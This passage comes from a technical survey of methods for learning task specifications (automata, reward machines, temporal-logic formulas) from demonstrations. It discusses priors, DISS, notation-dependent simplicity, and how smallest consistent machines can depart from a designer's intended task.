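The likelihood also favours strict tasks. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula doubles the formula's odds for every rule it contains, while a violation makes the formula much less likely. Shah and colleagues compared this with a likelihood that ignores the number of rules. When an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, the rule-counting version recovered the full task better, while the other gave more weight to simple formulas that placed few constraints on the agent.

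They also compared three priors on ordering. The first allows only a single chain that covers all the sub-tasks, the second allows several independent chains, and the third allows trees, in which a sub-task must come before all those below it. For the four places in fixed order, the tree prior was closer to the truth with few demonstrations because it gives long chains higher probability. With more demonstrations, the several-chain prior recovered the exact task, while the tree prior still missed some of the orderings after 30. In a second scenario, only three of five places had an order. With ten or more demonstrations, the several-chain and tree priors both had the true task among their top five candidates. The single-chain prior could not have found it because it gives that task probability zero.

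The same thing happens to the designer's automaton for the coffee task. The order template forbids any visit to the office before the coffee, so the formula rejects "oco", which the designer accepts. The avoidance template also rejects "cod", where the decoration breaks after delivery. With these three events, the designer's task has probability zero, no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

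In one test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. The true task required the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The participants also usually placed the fork before the spoon, though the task did not require it. Because only four demonstrations broke that order, the most probable formula under the tree prior included it as a requirement. Shah and colleagues had set the penalty so that one violation cancels four demonstrations that comply, so the four violations canceled only 16 of the other 67.

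Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, build an automaton with one state for each set of completed sub-goals that appears in the demonstrations. For example, a person building a tower with a green block on top of a red and a yellow one can place the red or the yellow block first, and both orders lead to the same state. Because the demonstrations determine the states, the method doesn't need to search over automaton sizes.

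The method assumes that the order in which sub-goals were completed never matters later. It also records each sub-goal only once per demonstration. If reaching the office is a sub-goal, an expert who passes the office, fetches coffee and returns to the office produces the word "oc", and the automaton marks the task complete as soon as the agent has the coffee.

### Priors without a fixed number of states

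Nonparametric priors allow infinitely many states, but any finite sample uses only a few. The best-known one for automata is the probabilistic deterministic infinite automaton, which David Pfau, Nicholas Bartlett and Frank Wood proposed in 2010. It covers automata that generate sequences probabilistically. Transitions tend to lead to states that many other transitions already lead to, and predictions average over many automata of different sizes.

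A simplified version shows how reuse limits size. Each time the data use a new transition, it goes to an existing state with probability proportional to the number of arrows already pointing there, counting one extra for the initial state, or to a new state with probability proportional to 1. The chance of a new state is then 1/2 for the first transition, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Each state is accepting with probability 1/2.

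The four coffee labels use three transitions. To fit the sample, the first (c from the start) and the third (o after c) must lead to new states, so only the second transition's target is undetermined. The posterior probability is 80% for three states and 20% for four. The learner needs no cap on the automaton's size, and it chooses targets for the six transitions that no trace uses only when it has to make a prediction.

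For example, the predicted probability that breaking a decoration at the start completes the coffee task comes entirely from the prior. It is 1/3 under a uniform prior over the 1,458 smallest machines, 1/5 under the self-loop prior with the number of states fixed at three, and 3/10 under the reuse prior.

In the early 1990s, Andreas Stolcke and Stephen Omohundro developed Bayesian model merging, which applies a prior to state merging. It starts with a model that stores every training sequence on its own path, then merges states as long as the posterior rises, that is, as long as the gain in prior probability from a smaller model exceeds the loss in likelihood. They applied it mainly to hidden Markov models, in which the current state is uncertain even when the sequence is known. The result depends on the order of the merges, so the procedure may stop at a model that is not the most probable.

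Both methods model sequences that don't depend on an agent's actions. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, note that existing priors over automata leave out the agent's actions and the policy that chose them. This is a serious gap for task automata, because actions can show what an agent is trying to do.

### DISS: a task from one or two demonstrations

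*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) combines a description-length prior with a likelihood based on actions. The method, DISS, looks for a DFA that explains a few unlabeled demonstrations, which may be incomplete or even fail at the task.

The test environment is an 8 × 8 grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. With probability 1/32, wind pushes the agent down regardless of its action. The true task is to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. If the agent touches water, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges. In one demonstration, the agent slips into water, visits a drying tile and then continues toward a recharging tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the visit to the drying tile would be an unnecessary detour.

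The prior in DISS depends on the length of a DFA's encoding, which lists the number of states n, the accepting (or rejecting) states and the m transitions that are not self-loops. This length is of order m log n, because each listed transition includes its states. Self-loops take no bits, so irrelevant events add almost nothing to the length. Suppose the designer's coffee machine reads 20 events, of which only c, o and d matter. A full transition table for its four states takes 4 × 20 × 2 = 160 bits. The four transitions that change the state take about 33 bits if each entry lists a source, an event and a target.

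**The likelihood.** DISS models the demonstrator with the principle of maximum causal entropy. Among all policies that complete the task equally often, this principle selects the one whose choices are most random given what the agent knows at each moment. The planner works backward from the end of an episode:

- A complete path has value λ if it satisfies the task and 0 if it does not.
- The value Q of an action is the average value of the situations it may lead to.
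- The value V of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over its actions.
- The agent takes an action with probability e^(Q − V).

λ measures how competent the demonstrator is, and the experiments set it to 10. If one action guarantees success and another guarantees failure, the agent chooses the second about once in 22,000 times. If both guarantee success and leave equally many ways to continue, it chooses each half the time. A detour that lowers the chance of success is therefore improbable when a direct path would complete the task. The surprise h of a task is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that this agent would produce the demonstrations.

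Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, tested this likelihood without a prior. They scored eight candidate tasks on six demonstrations of a similar grid task, including one failed demonstration. The scores are log-likelihoods relative to the task that every path satisfies.

| Candidate task | Score |
|---|---|
| Anything | 0 |
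| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules (true task) | 27 |

The true task was e¹² ≈ 163,000 times as likely as the runner-up, which omits the lava rule. A simplicity prior would have to penalize that rule by more than 12 nats, or about 17 bits, to reverse the result. The comparison included only eight candidates, all written by the researchers. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia called good priors "essential" for avoiding overfitting but left open how to set them.

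**The combined score.** DISS minimises an energy,

U = size + θ × h,

and treats e^(−U) as proportional to the posterior. The weight θ sets how much the demonstrations count against the prior, and the experiments use θ = 1. By the paper's definitions, size is in bits and h uses natural logarithms, so each bit of description divides a DFA's probability by e instead of 2. The penalty depends on the length of the whole description, so the growing number of larger machines does not overwhelm it as in the halving prior.

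**The search.** An automaton has no gradient to follow, since its transitions cannot change gradually. DISS therefore searches through invented labelled examples:

1. A SAT solver lists the first 20 DFAs, in order of size, that fit the current examples. DISS picks one at random, with a strong preference for small ones.
2. The planner computes how an agent with that task would behave. DISS then looks for a point where the demonstrator could have left its path and where a change in the value of leaving would most reduce the surprise.
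3. DISS samples a path that leaves at that point and reverses its label. If leaving looks too attractive, it takes a path that the current DFA accepts and labels it a failure. If leaving looks too unattractive, it takes a rejected path and labels it a success.
4. Simulated annealing decides whether to keep the new DFA and its examples. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the best sets of examples so far.

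In the water example, step 3 picks the direct path from the water to the recharging tile and labels it a failure. A small DFA that fits this label has to distinguish a wet agent from a dry one.

In the first experimental setting, DISS received two complete demonstrations and could choose any DFA over the four tile colours. In the second, it received one unfinished demonstration and considered only DFAs that require recharging and avoiding lava. The experiments compared DISS with a search that lists DFAs by size and a version of DISS that chooses the point of departure at random. DISS found DFAs with lower energy in far fewer rounds than either. In the first setting, it took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for the search by size and 764 for the random version. In the second, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable DFA.

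The best DFAs in both settings included the drying rule, and in the first setting DISS also learned that lava leads to a trap. But these DFAs accepted different words from the true DFA after one kind of tile. Reaching that tile effectively ended the episode in that grid with a planning horizon of 15 steps, so many of these DFAs had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude more generally that a learner cannot use demonstrations to distinguish two tasks that lead to nearly the same behaviour unless it has a strong prior or other information.

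*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with two demonstrations and added a large language model. Given a description of the task, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a sequence of colours is acceptable. Without these answers, the runs did not find a DFA with energy as low as the true one's before the search ended. Since lower energy means a better score, this suggests that the search was the problem. With up to 32 questions per round, many runs found the true DFA. Even when the description contained all the rules, the method needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations.

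Both experiments used essentially one task in one small grid, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it would.

### How much of the answer comes from the prior

A prior can encode preferences that a state count cannot. It can favour prohibitions, penalise irrelevant events only lightly, and rule out tasks that the designer considers absurd. One objection is that the designer then supplies the answer through the prior. In the extreme case, if the prior gives the designer's machine a probability of 99%, that machine would be selected without any traces.

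This objection is strongest when two models give the same probability to every history a policy can produce. Murjani and Patel prove that no amount of data from that policy then changes the odds between the models. In their simplest example, an agent in a corridor can either "wait" or "run". One model has three states and remembers a cue from the start of the corridor, which running to the far end reveals. The other has one state and predicts a coin toss whatever the agent does. An agent that always waits visits every state in which the first model remembers the cue, but its observations never distinguish the two models, so a learner that prefers fewer states would favour the one-state model forever. In simulations of four such environments, with ten random seeds each, the evidence for either model over the other was exactly zero every time.

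The coffee task has the same problem if the agent never steps on a decoration. The designer's machine and the three-state machine that ignores d then agree on every observed word. Under the table code, the prior odds are about 6,800 to 1 against the designer's machine, and the posterior odds are the same even after a million such episodes. To reverse these odds, the designer has to choose a prior that adds more than 12.7 bits in favour of the prohibition.

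This does not make a state count more neutral, because a state count is also a prior, and here it adds 12.7 bits against the prohibition. It is more useful to distinguish a prior that a designer fixes once for many tasks from one that they adjust for each task. If "agents should usually avoid breaking things" helps across a hundred tasks, the designer has to write it down only once.

The experiments only partly meet that standard. Shah and colleagues used the same numerical settings in every domain, but their results depended on which ordering prior they chose. Topper and colleagues used the same self-loop preference in all three grids, but gave the learner the true number of states in each. The DISS experiments merged repeated colours into one, which favours tasks that need no counting. L\*LM moves part of the prior into a language model, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that the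 model's biases may then enter the task.

Murjani and Patel offer a way to rely less on the prior. Given two candidate models and a policy, their algorithm explores the pairs of states that the two models can reach together. It either certifies that the policy's data can never distinguish the models or finds a state and an action where they differ. Its running time grows linearly with the number of state pairs. In the corridor, the missing experiment is "run". In the coffee task, it is stepping on a decoration, which is what the prohibition is meant to prevent.

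## Simplicity depends on the notation

Counting states, adding up the bits of a transition table and counting rules all measure the length of a description, and one task can have many descriptions. A task with a short description in one notation may need a very long one in another, or be impossible to express. So the task a learner picks as the simplest consistent one depends partly on the notation.

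### Visiting places and counting visits

Suppose an agent must visit k places in any order. A DFA for this task must track which places the agent has already visited. If two words lead through different sets of places, some place p is in one set but not the other. If the agent then visits every place except p, it completes the task after one word but not the other, so the two words must lead to different states. There are 2ᵏ sets, so the DFA needs 2ᵏ states.

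Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) describes the same task much more briefly. An LTLf formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. The name of an event is true at the steps where that event occurs. The other building blocks are "and", "or", "not" and these operators:

- X φ: there is a next step, and φ is true there.
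- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step until then.

The task is then F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₖ. Counting one node for each event name and each operator, this formula has 3k − 1 nodes. A third option is to use k DFAs and accept a word only if all of them accept it. Each DFA covers one place and has two states, "not yet" and "visited". Ten places take 20 states in total, compared with 1,024 for a single DFA.

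If the agent must visit the places in a fixed order, a single DFA needs only k + 1 states. The formula F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ … F pₖ)) has 3k − 1 nodes, as many as the formula for visiting them in any order. If the traces fit both tasks, a learner that minimizes states chooses the fixed order, while for a learner that minimizes nodes the two tasks are tied.

Counting tasks favour DFAs. Suppose each visit to a switch, written a, toggles a light that must be off at the end, so a must occur an even number of times. Two states are enough, but no LTLf formula describes this task. To see why, consider words made up only of a's. As such words get longer, the truth value of any formula eventually settles:

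- An event name has the same value on all of these words.
- A combination with "and", "or" or "not" settles once its parts have settled.
- X φ has the value that φ has on the word with one a fewer, so it settles one step later than φ.
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true, or if φ is true and φ U ψ is true on the word with one a fewer. Once φ and ψ have settled, it stops changing too.

The correct answer keeps alternating as words get longer, so no formula can match it on all of them. A formula that is right for every word of one to ten a's needs at least nine nested X operators. Any finite sample has a consistent formula, but the formula grows with the length of the longest word. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, explain that automata can express more than temporal formulas because temporal formulas are equivalent to first-order logic, while automata are equivalent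 to monadic second-order logic, which is stronger.

### How far the sizes can diverge

A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions from a state for the same event, and it accepts a word if at least one path ends in an accepting state. For the task "the tenth event from the end is a", 11 states are enough. On each a, the automaton can either stay in its start state or move to a chain of states that counts nine more events. A DFA has only one path for each word, so its state must record which of the last ten events were a's. If two words differ in one of those positions, adding the same events to both can make that position the tenth from the end, and then only one word should be accepted. The DFA therefore needs 2¹⁰ states.

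| Task | DFA states | Nondeterministic states | Nodes in a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten places in any order | 1,024 | 1,024 | 29 |
| Ten places in a fixed order | 11 | 11 | 29 |
| Tenth event from the end is a | 1,024 | 11 | 15 |
| Even number of a's | 2 | 2 | impossible |

A formula can be doubly exponentially smaller than an equivalent DFA. Suppose an agent sees a series of four-digit binary codes, each after a marker #, and must then enter one of them after a marker $. A DFA needs a separate state for each set of codes that could have appeared, because any two sets differ in a code that is correct for only one of them. With 16 possible codes, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sets. A formula needs only 98 nodes to require that, after some #, each of the next four events matches the corresponding event after $. With five digits, the formula has 132 nodes and the DFA has at least 2³² (about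 4.3 billion) states. A nondeterministic automaton falls in between in size, because it can guess which code the agent will enter and store only that one.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) learn both DFAs and LTLf formulas in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. They note, however, that checking whether one formula accepts everything another accepts is inherently harder than the same check for DFAs.

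### Conditions on edges

Six propositions give 64 letters, so each state of an ordinary DFA needs 64 transitions. A symbolic automaton instead puts logical conditions on its edges, such as "coffee and not decoration", and one edge covers every letter that meets its condition.

A state count ignores the conditions on the edges. In a two-state machine, the edge from the start to an absorbing "done" state can carry any subset of the 64 letters, so 2⁶⁴ machines (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) count as equally simple. One completes the task when the agent reaches the office. Another completes it when an odd number of the six propositions are true. Written as a list of alternatives, the odd-number condition has 32 combinations of six literals (propositions or their negations), or 192 literals in all.

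This freedom lets a learner fit coincidences in the data. Suppose the task is coffee and then the office, and each of ten successful episodes ends on a different letter because irrelevant propositions happen to be true. If none of these letters appears anywhere else in the data, a two-state machine that completes the task on any of them fits the data with one state fewer than the correct machine. But listing the ten letters takes up to 60 literals, while "coffee" and then "office" takes two, so a learner that counts literals would choose the correct machine.

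Counting edges penalises a choice between alternatives but not a long list of requirements. In ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues break ties between automata with equally few states by counting rules. Their count includes one rule for each edge and one for each literal, so it penalises both alternatives and long lists of requirements.

When ISA allows only one edge between two states, some tasks need extra states and others have no automaton. If coffee or tea *completes* the task, no number of states is enough. The edge into the accepting state would have to apply when only coffee occurs and when only tea occurs, so it could require neither and would also apply when nothing occurs. ISA would keep adding states without finding a solution unless the designer raised the limit to two edges.

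Furelos-Blanco and colleagues state that their automata are minimal only for a given limit, and note that the papers on two rival learners, including JIRP, do not mention this dependence. They also learned from JIRP's developers that each edge in a JIRP automaton carries a single letter (one set of propositions) rather than a formula. "Fewest states" therefore means different things for ISA and JIRP.

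### Several small DFAs

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* describes a task as a set of DFAs that must all accept. The designer fixes the number of DFAs, and the algorithm searches for their sizes. It starts with the smallest list of sizes and uses a SAT solver to check whether DFAs of those sizes fit the examples. If they do, it records the solution and skips any list that is at least as large in every position and larger in at least one. If they don't, it tries each list with one more state in one of the DFAs.

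The algorithm returns one solution for each list of DFA sizes that no other solution beats. For example, it can return both a pair of three-state DFAs and a pair with two and four states, because neither pair is smaller in every position. The designer still has to choose between them.

In one example, the agent had to observe two pairs of symbols, each in the right order. The algorithm found one small DFA for each pair, while a single DFA for the same language has nine states. If each small DFA has three states and four events, their tables take 44 bits in total, and the nine-state table takes 123.

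The search for several DFAs is slower than the search for one. With ten examples and a time limit of ten minutes, it handled up to 11 DFAs for tasks with two symbols and up to eight for tasks with four. With two DFAs and four symbols, it handled up to 190 examples.

The researchers then put this algorithm inside DISS, where each task has a prior weight of e^(−size). The size of a DFA with m states, s events, f accepting states and z transitions that change the state is

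3 + 2 ln m + 2 ln s + (f + 1) ln m + z(ln s + 2 ln m).

For several DFAs, one adds their sizes and subtracts the parts that they share. Applying these formulas to tasks with three events gives the following sizes:

| Task | One DFA | Several DFAs |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office, no broken decoration before delivery | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| The same, but no broken decoration at any time | 30.1 | 22.1 |
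| Three places in any order | 76.6 | 22.2 |
| Three places in a fixed order | 22.4 | at most 22.4 |

With one DFA, the designer's coffee task has 48 times the weight of the stricter task, because the stricter one needs an extra edge from "done" to the trap. With several DFAs, the stricter task has about 65 times the weight of the designer's, because it splits into "coffee, then office", which takes three states, and "no decoration ever", which takes two. The designer's task does not split this way, since any DFA with three or fewer states that accepts all of its successes also accepts "ocdco", in which a decoration breaks before delivery. The same traces can therefore lead to different prohibitions, depending on whether the learner uses one DFA or several. For three places, with one DFA, a task that requires a fixed order has more than 10²³ times the weight of one that allows any order, but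 with several DFAs the two weigh about the same.

The experiment used the grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles from the original DISS tests, and the same two demonstrations. The set of DFAs it found matched the intended task exactly, whereas the single DFA from the original test allowed the agent to visit two kinds of tile in a forbidden order. This is probably because a single DFA needs a separate edge from every state for a prohibition that always applies, and it saves bits by omitting the edges that the demonstrations don't test. Both versions took a similar time and used a similar number of invented examples, fewer than 60. The notation suited this task because the task consists of separate rules, but one task in one grid does not show how often the notation will suit others.

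### The shortest consistent formula

Neider and Gavran's learner searches for a shortest temporal formula much as the SAT search looks for a smallest DFA. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it uses a solver to look for a consistent formula with n distinct subformulas. The variables encode each node's operator or proposition, its connections to other nodes, and its truth value at each step of each trace. The original version works on infinite traces that eventually repeat, but the method extends to finite ones.

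Formula size needs some limit, because one can always write a formula that records the first difference between every positive and every negative example. Neider and Gavran regard such formulas as overfitting, and they argue that people understand short formulas more easily. Several shortest formulas with different meanings may fit the same sample, and their method does not rank them.

The shortest LTLf formulas that fit the four coffee labels have two nodes. They are X o, which requires the second event to be o, and X true, which requires only a second event. ISA's smallest rule set defines the same task as X true. X o accepts "do", in which the agent breaks a decoration and then reaches the office without coffee. The smallest DFA for X o has four states, so it is not among the 1,458 smallest machines for the same labels.

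Even within one logic, researchers measure size differently. *LTL$_f$ Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) counts every node of the syntax tree, while Neider and Gavran count a repeated subformula once. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses size and temporal depth, the maximum nesting of temporal operators. It gives G(p → F(¬q)) a size of 5, so a negated event such as ¬q counts as one node.

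These details change how much a prohibition adds to a formula's size. "Coffee, then office" is F(c ∧ F o), which has five nodes under all three counts. The designer's task is ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)). This has nine nodes in the full syntax tree, but seven if the repeated ¬d is counted only once or if each ¬d counts as a single node. The prohibition therefore adds four nodes in the full syntax tree and two under the other counts. It doesn't change the temporal depth, which is two for both formulas.

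Neider and Gavran tested their learner on 192 samples generated from common formula patterns, adding an irrelevant proposition as noise. The exact search often ran out of time once the total length of the traces exceeded about 2,000. They also built a faster learner that finds short formulas for small subsets of the data and combines them in a decision tree. With the best settings, it finished on every sample and took 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the shortest ones, although about 70% were the same size.

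Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, also look for a compact formula. Their learner searches through formula skeletons and builds an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches at once and require all of them to succeed. It then reads the formula off the automaton. Such an automaton needs only about one state per subformula, so its number of states is close to the number of subformulas.

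### Agreement up to a constant

A common reply is that the choice of notation matters only up to a constant. This is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin established independently in the 1960s. If two programming languages can each express any program, one can write an interpreter for the first in the second. That interpreter, followed by an object's shortest description in the first language, then describes the object in the second. The same works in the other direction, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, however complex the object is.

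The theorem does not cover the notations in this section, because none of them is a general programming language. No constant bounds the gap between 2ᵏ states and 3k − 1 nodes, and the even-number task has no LTLf formula.

A designer could avoid that problem by measuring a task by the length of the shortest program that prints its DFA. The theorem then applies, but its constant can be larger than the task's whole description. A bare Python function that runs a DFA from its table takes about 55 characters, or 440 bits, while the table of a four-state DFA over three events takes 28 bits. Two languages whose shortest programs differ in length by at most 440 bits can therefore rank four-state tasks in any order.

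A much smaller constant can also change which machine is simplest. One code from the discussion of Occam learning theory reserves a one-bit codeword for a machine that rewards broken decorations. The lengths this code assigns never differ from those of the plain table code by more than 27 bits, yet it makes that machine the simplest of all.

The constant matters less for large tasks. The table for visiting ten places in any order takes about 103,000 bits, so 440 bits hardly affect it. Enough data also outweighs the constant, but this can take many examples. Under the bound for codes fixed in advance, an extra 440 bits requires about 3,050 more examples to guarantee the same 10% error.

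### Notations a designer can defend

The learning bounds hold for any code fixed in advance, so they cannot choose a notation. The designer needs other grounds.

The notation must at least be able to express the task. A designer who expects tasks that involve counting modulo some number should not use LTLf, and one who expects a task to end on either of two events should not limit ISA to one edge between states.

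Past tasks are the best evidence for choosing a notation. A designer who has already written twenty automata by hand can encode them in several notations and choose the one with the shortest total. If typical tasks have short encodings in that notation, the simplest automaton consistent with the traces is more likely to be the intended one. Choosing among eight notations takes three bits, which adds about 21 examples to the bound at 10% error. The designer has to choose before seeing the new traces, and the choice helps only if the next task resembles the old ones.

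It is also reasonable to require that irrelevant changes not affect the ranking. Adding a fourth proposition that is irrelevant to the task increases the table of a four-state machine from 68 to 132 bits, while its states, edges and literals stay the same. Counting literals has a similar weakness, because the count depends on which propositions the sensors report. If one sensor reports "hot drink", the condition "coffee or tea" takes one literal instead of two. Counting states avoids this problem because it ignores how the conditions are written, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a natural condition from an arbitrary list of letters.

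Counting states is useful in practice when an agent has to learn a policy for the task. In the office grid, each machine state adds 432 values to learn, so visiting ten places in any order requires about 442,000. Writing the task as ten two-state DFAs or as a short formula does not reduce this number, because the agent still has to know which of the 1,024 combinations of places it has visited. The state count therefore helps estimate how much training a task needs, but that is not evidence about which task the designer meant.

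## How the smallest machine departs from the intended task

The machine with the fewest states can still be the wrong one for the designer's task. A learner that minimises states adds a state only when it must distinguish two histories to fit the traces. If no trace shows that two situations differ, the smallest machine can treat them as one, even when the difference matters to the designer.

### When the data force an extra state

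Two histories need different states if the traces contain the same continuation after both, with different resulting labels. In the coffee task, the event o separates "has coffee" from "nothing yet" in this way. Larger samples can also require another state indirectly, when every way of assigning the histories to n states contradicts some label.

A designer can test any state of their machine except the initial one by deleting it and redirecting every transition that entered it to another state. If the reduced machine still gives every observed trace its label, the designer's machine is not a smallest consistent machine, so the learner will not return it.

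The trap state in the coffee machine often fails this test. If no trace contains d, then d can lead to any state. If d occurs only as the last event of a trace, sending it back to "nothing yet" also works, because both states reject. The redirected machine gives a wrong label only when the agent breaks a decoration and then fetches and delivers coffee. So without the dead-end labels of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the smallest machine will have a trap state only if the data include traces in which the agent makes a mistake and then does the rest of the task correctly.

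### A failed episode that makes the machine worse

In all 1,458 three-state machines from the running example, acceptance is reachable from every state, so none has a trap state and none can forbid d permanently. Of these machines, 486 accept the single event "d", and 918 accept "dco", in which the agent breaks a decoration and then delivers the coffee.

Showing the learner a failure may not fix the problem. Suppose the designer adds "cco", labeled "accept" because picking up coffee twice does no harm, and "dco", labeled "reject". The sample now has six words. Three states are still enough to fit it, but every three-state DFA that does so accepts "d".

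The proof uses the states S, C and A from before. The original four labels make A the only accepting state, and they require c to lead from S to C and o to lead from C to A. The event d must lead from S to one of the three states:

- If d leads to S, then "dco" ends in the same state as "co", which is A. But the sample rejects "dco".
- If d leads to C, then "dco" ends in the same state as "cco", which is also A. The sample rules this out too.
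- So d leads to A, and the machine accepts "d".

There are 108 such machines. In one, breaking a decoration completes the task, and picking up coffee afterwards returns the machine to the start. It labels all six words correctly. An agent trained on it will break a decoration immediately, because that takes one event instead of two.

The two extra words raised the share of smallest machines that accept "d" from a third to 100%. This is because the learner needs a state for "a decoration is broken" that differs from both "nothing yet" and "has coffee", and the only other state in a three-state machine is "done".

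If the sample also rejects "d", then d cannot lead to A either, so no three-state machine fits. The designer's four-state machine labels all seven words correctly, so the smallest consistent size is now four. A designer who requires "done" to be absorbing gets the same minimum from the original six words alone, since all 108 machines have a transition out of A.

The fourth state need not be a trap. The seven words fit 41,472 four-state DFAs, and in only 960 of them is it impossible to recover from an initial d. In some of the others, a second broken decoration cancels the first. The following eleven episodes, with a label on every prefix, leave only the designer's machine:

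| Episodes | What they establish |
|---|---|
| coc, coo, cod | A completed task stays complete |
| cco | A second coffee changes nothing |
| oo, oco | An early visit to the office changes nothing |
| dco, dcco, doco, ddco | A decoration broken at the start ruins the task for good |
| cdco | A decoration broken while carrying coffee does the same |

Eleven short episodes are far fewer than the PAC bound of 225 examples, but they are hard to collect. In five of them, the agent breaks a decoration and still goes on to fetch and deliver coffee. An agent that has learned to avoid decorations rarely does this, and no agent can do it if the environment ends an episode as soon as a decoration breaks.

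### Success and failure in one state

A reward machine can merge states that a DFA must keep separate, such as "done" and "trap" in the coffee task. This is harmless if only the rewards matter. However, a learner given only behaviour may merge success and failure even when their rewards differ.

Shehab and colleagues show this departure in their work on inferring a reward machine from an optimal agent's actions. They call the machine's states "nodes" to distinguish them from the environment's states. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. These probabilities depend on the environment's state and the machine's current node.

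The learner sees the events but neither the node nor the rewards. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each environment state and each sequence of events that can lead there, record the agent's action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call this record the prefix tree policy.
2. Find pairs of sequences after which the agent acts differently in the same environment state. These sequences must lead to different nodes, because otherwise the agent would act the same way.
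3. Use a SAT solver to find the smallest transition graph that separates all these pairs, trying one node, then two, and so on.
4. Compute rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal for that graph, with a standard method for inferring rewards from actions.

For example, an agent that must patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D will head for B from a given cell if it has visited only A, but for C from the same cell if it has visited A and then B, so the two histories need different nodes. Unlike in the coffee task, the learner has no labels and can use only differences in behaviour.

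Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to record sequences up to length |S| × u_max², where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side, as in the shorter bound on JIRP's episodes. If the learned machine wrongly merges two long sequences, cutting out their loops gives two sequences within the limit that it also merges, although the agent still acts differently after them. A machine that separates all such pairs up to the limit therefore separates the longer ones too.

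With a record of that length, the method provably returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that both lead to the same behaviour in that environment. Machines that give the same rewards for the same events are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards.

**Four examples.** The table shows how the method performed, with the sufficient length calculated for the number of nodes allowed.

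| Task | Environment states | Nodes allowed | Sufficient length | Length used | Graphs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | The true one, up to renaming |
| Stack blocks in configurations a, b, c | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| Stack blocks in a, then b, without passing d | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |
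| The same task | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | 1, up to renaming |

In the first three tasks, the learner recovered the true transition graph from sequences far shorter than the theorem requires. Shorter sequences are enough when all the graphs that fit them are equivalent, which the solver can check by listing those graphs. The length needed also depends on the environment. In the hallway version of the patrol, the agent passes through a hallway between rooms, so the shortest sequence that reaches the last node has five events instead of three.

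In the patrol task, the researchers also tested the assumption that staying in the same kind of cell for longer never changes the node. The assumption reduced the number of pairs to separate from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8 seconds. The learner recovered the same machine with or without it.

In the fourth task, three blocks stand on three piles, and the robot must stack them in configuration a and then in configuration b without passing through a bad configuration, d. The true machine has four nodes: the start, a reached, success and failure. After success, the robot earns 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and then 0 forever.

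After either "a, b", which the designer wanted, or "a, d, b", which the designer prohibited, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the bonus for randomness makes it choose uniformly among all its actions. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 graphs fit, because the data do not determine how to divide the finished histories between two nodes with identical behaviour. With three nodes allowed, the solver finds a single graph up to renaming, in which one end node covers both outcomes.

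The smaller machine can still make the robot avoid d, because its transitions can give different rewards. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiments, a reward of 1 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A three-node machine can therefore give a reward of 10 once for reaching b and 0.2 once for reaching d, and nothing after that. In this environment, the robot would behave exactly as it did under the true machine. But once the robot has finished, the smaller machine has no record of whether the robot passed through d.

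Whether this counts as an error depends on what the machine is for. Shehab and colleagues define the target as a policy-equivalent machine with the fewest nodes, so the three-node machine is correct by their definition. It becomes wrong if the designer extends the task, for example by requiring the robot to glue the blocks together after stacking them correctly. If the designer attaches the gluing step to the end node, the robot earns the gluing reward even after it has passed through d. The substitute rewards also depend on the discount factor, so an agent that discounts future rewards more heavily might behave differently under the two machines.

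More data on the agent's behavior would not help. The learner already has data on how the agent behaves after every sequence of up to eight events, including those that pass through d, and longer sequences would only show more random actions. Observing the rewards would immediately distinguish the two outcomes.

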